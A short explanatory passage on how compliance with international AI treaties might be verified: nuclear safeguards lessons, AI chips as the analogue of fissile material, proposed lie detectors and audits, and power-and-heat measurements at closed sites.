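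Inspectors can miss a whole programme if they visit only the sites a government declares. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that nuclear safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which relied on undeclared sites and foreign suppliers until it came to light in 1991. The failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency broader inspection powers, but only in states that consent to it. Nuclear inspectors have long concentrated on uranium and plutonium production because the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to those materials, but companies sell them by the million for ordinary business.

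The AI Futures Project wants to speed up work on reliable lie detectors and on ways to audit an AI system without revealing its owner's secrets. It calls these "silver bullet" technologies. A working lie detector could expose even a small secret team if the team's government let foreigners question its staff.

Some places will probably stay closed whatever a treaty says. China would hardly let foreign inspectors into its leaders' wartime bunker, and the United States would presumably refuse a similar request. Inspectors might instead measure the electricity entering such a site and the heat leaving it. A reading of 5 MW would rule out a 100,000-chip cluster without revealing what was inside, but it could not rule out a few thousand chips.
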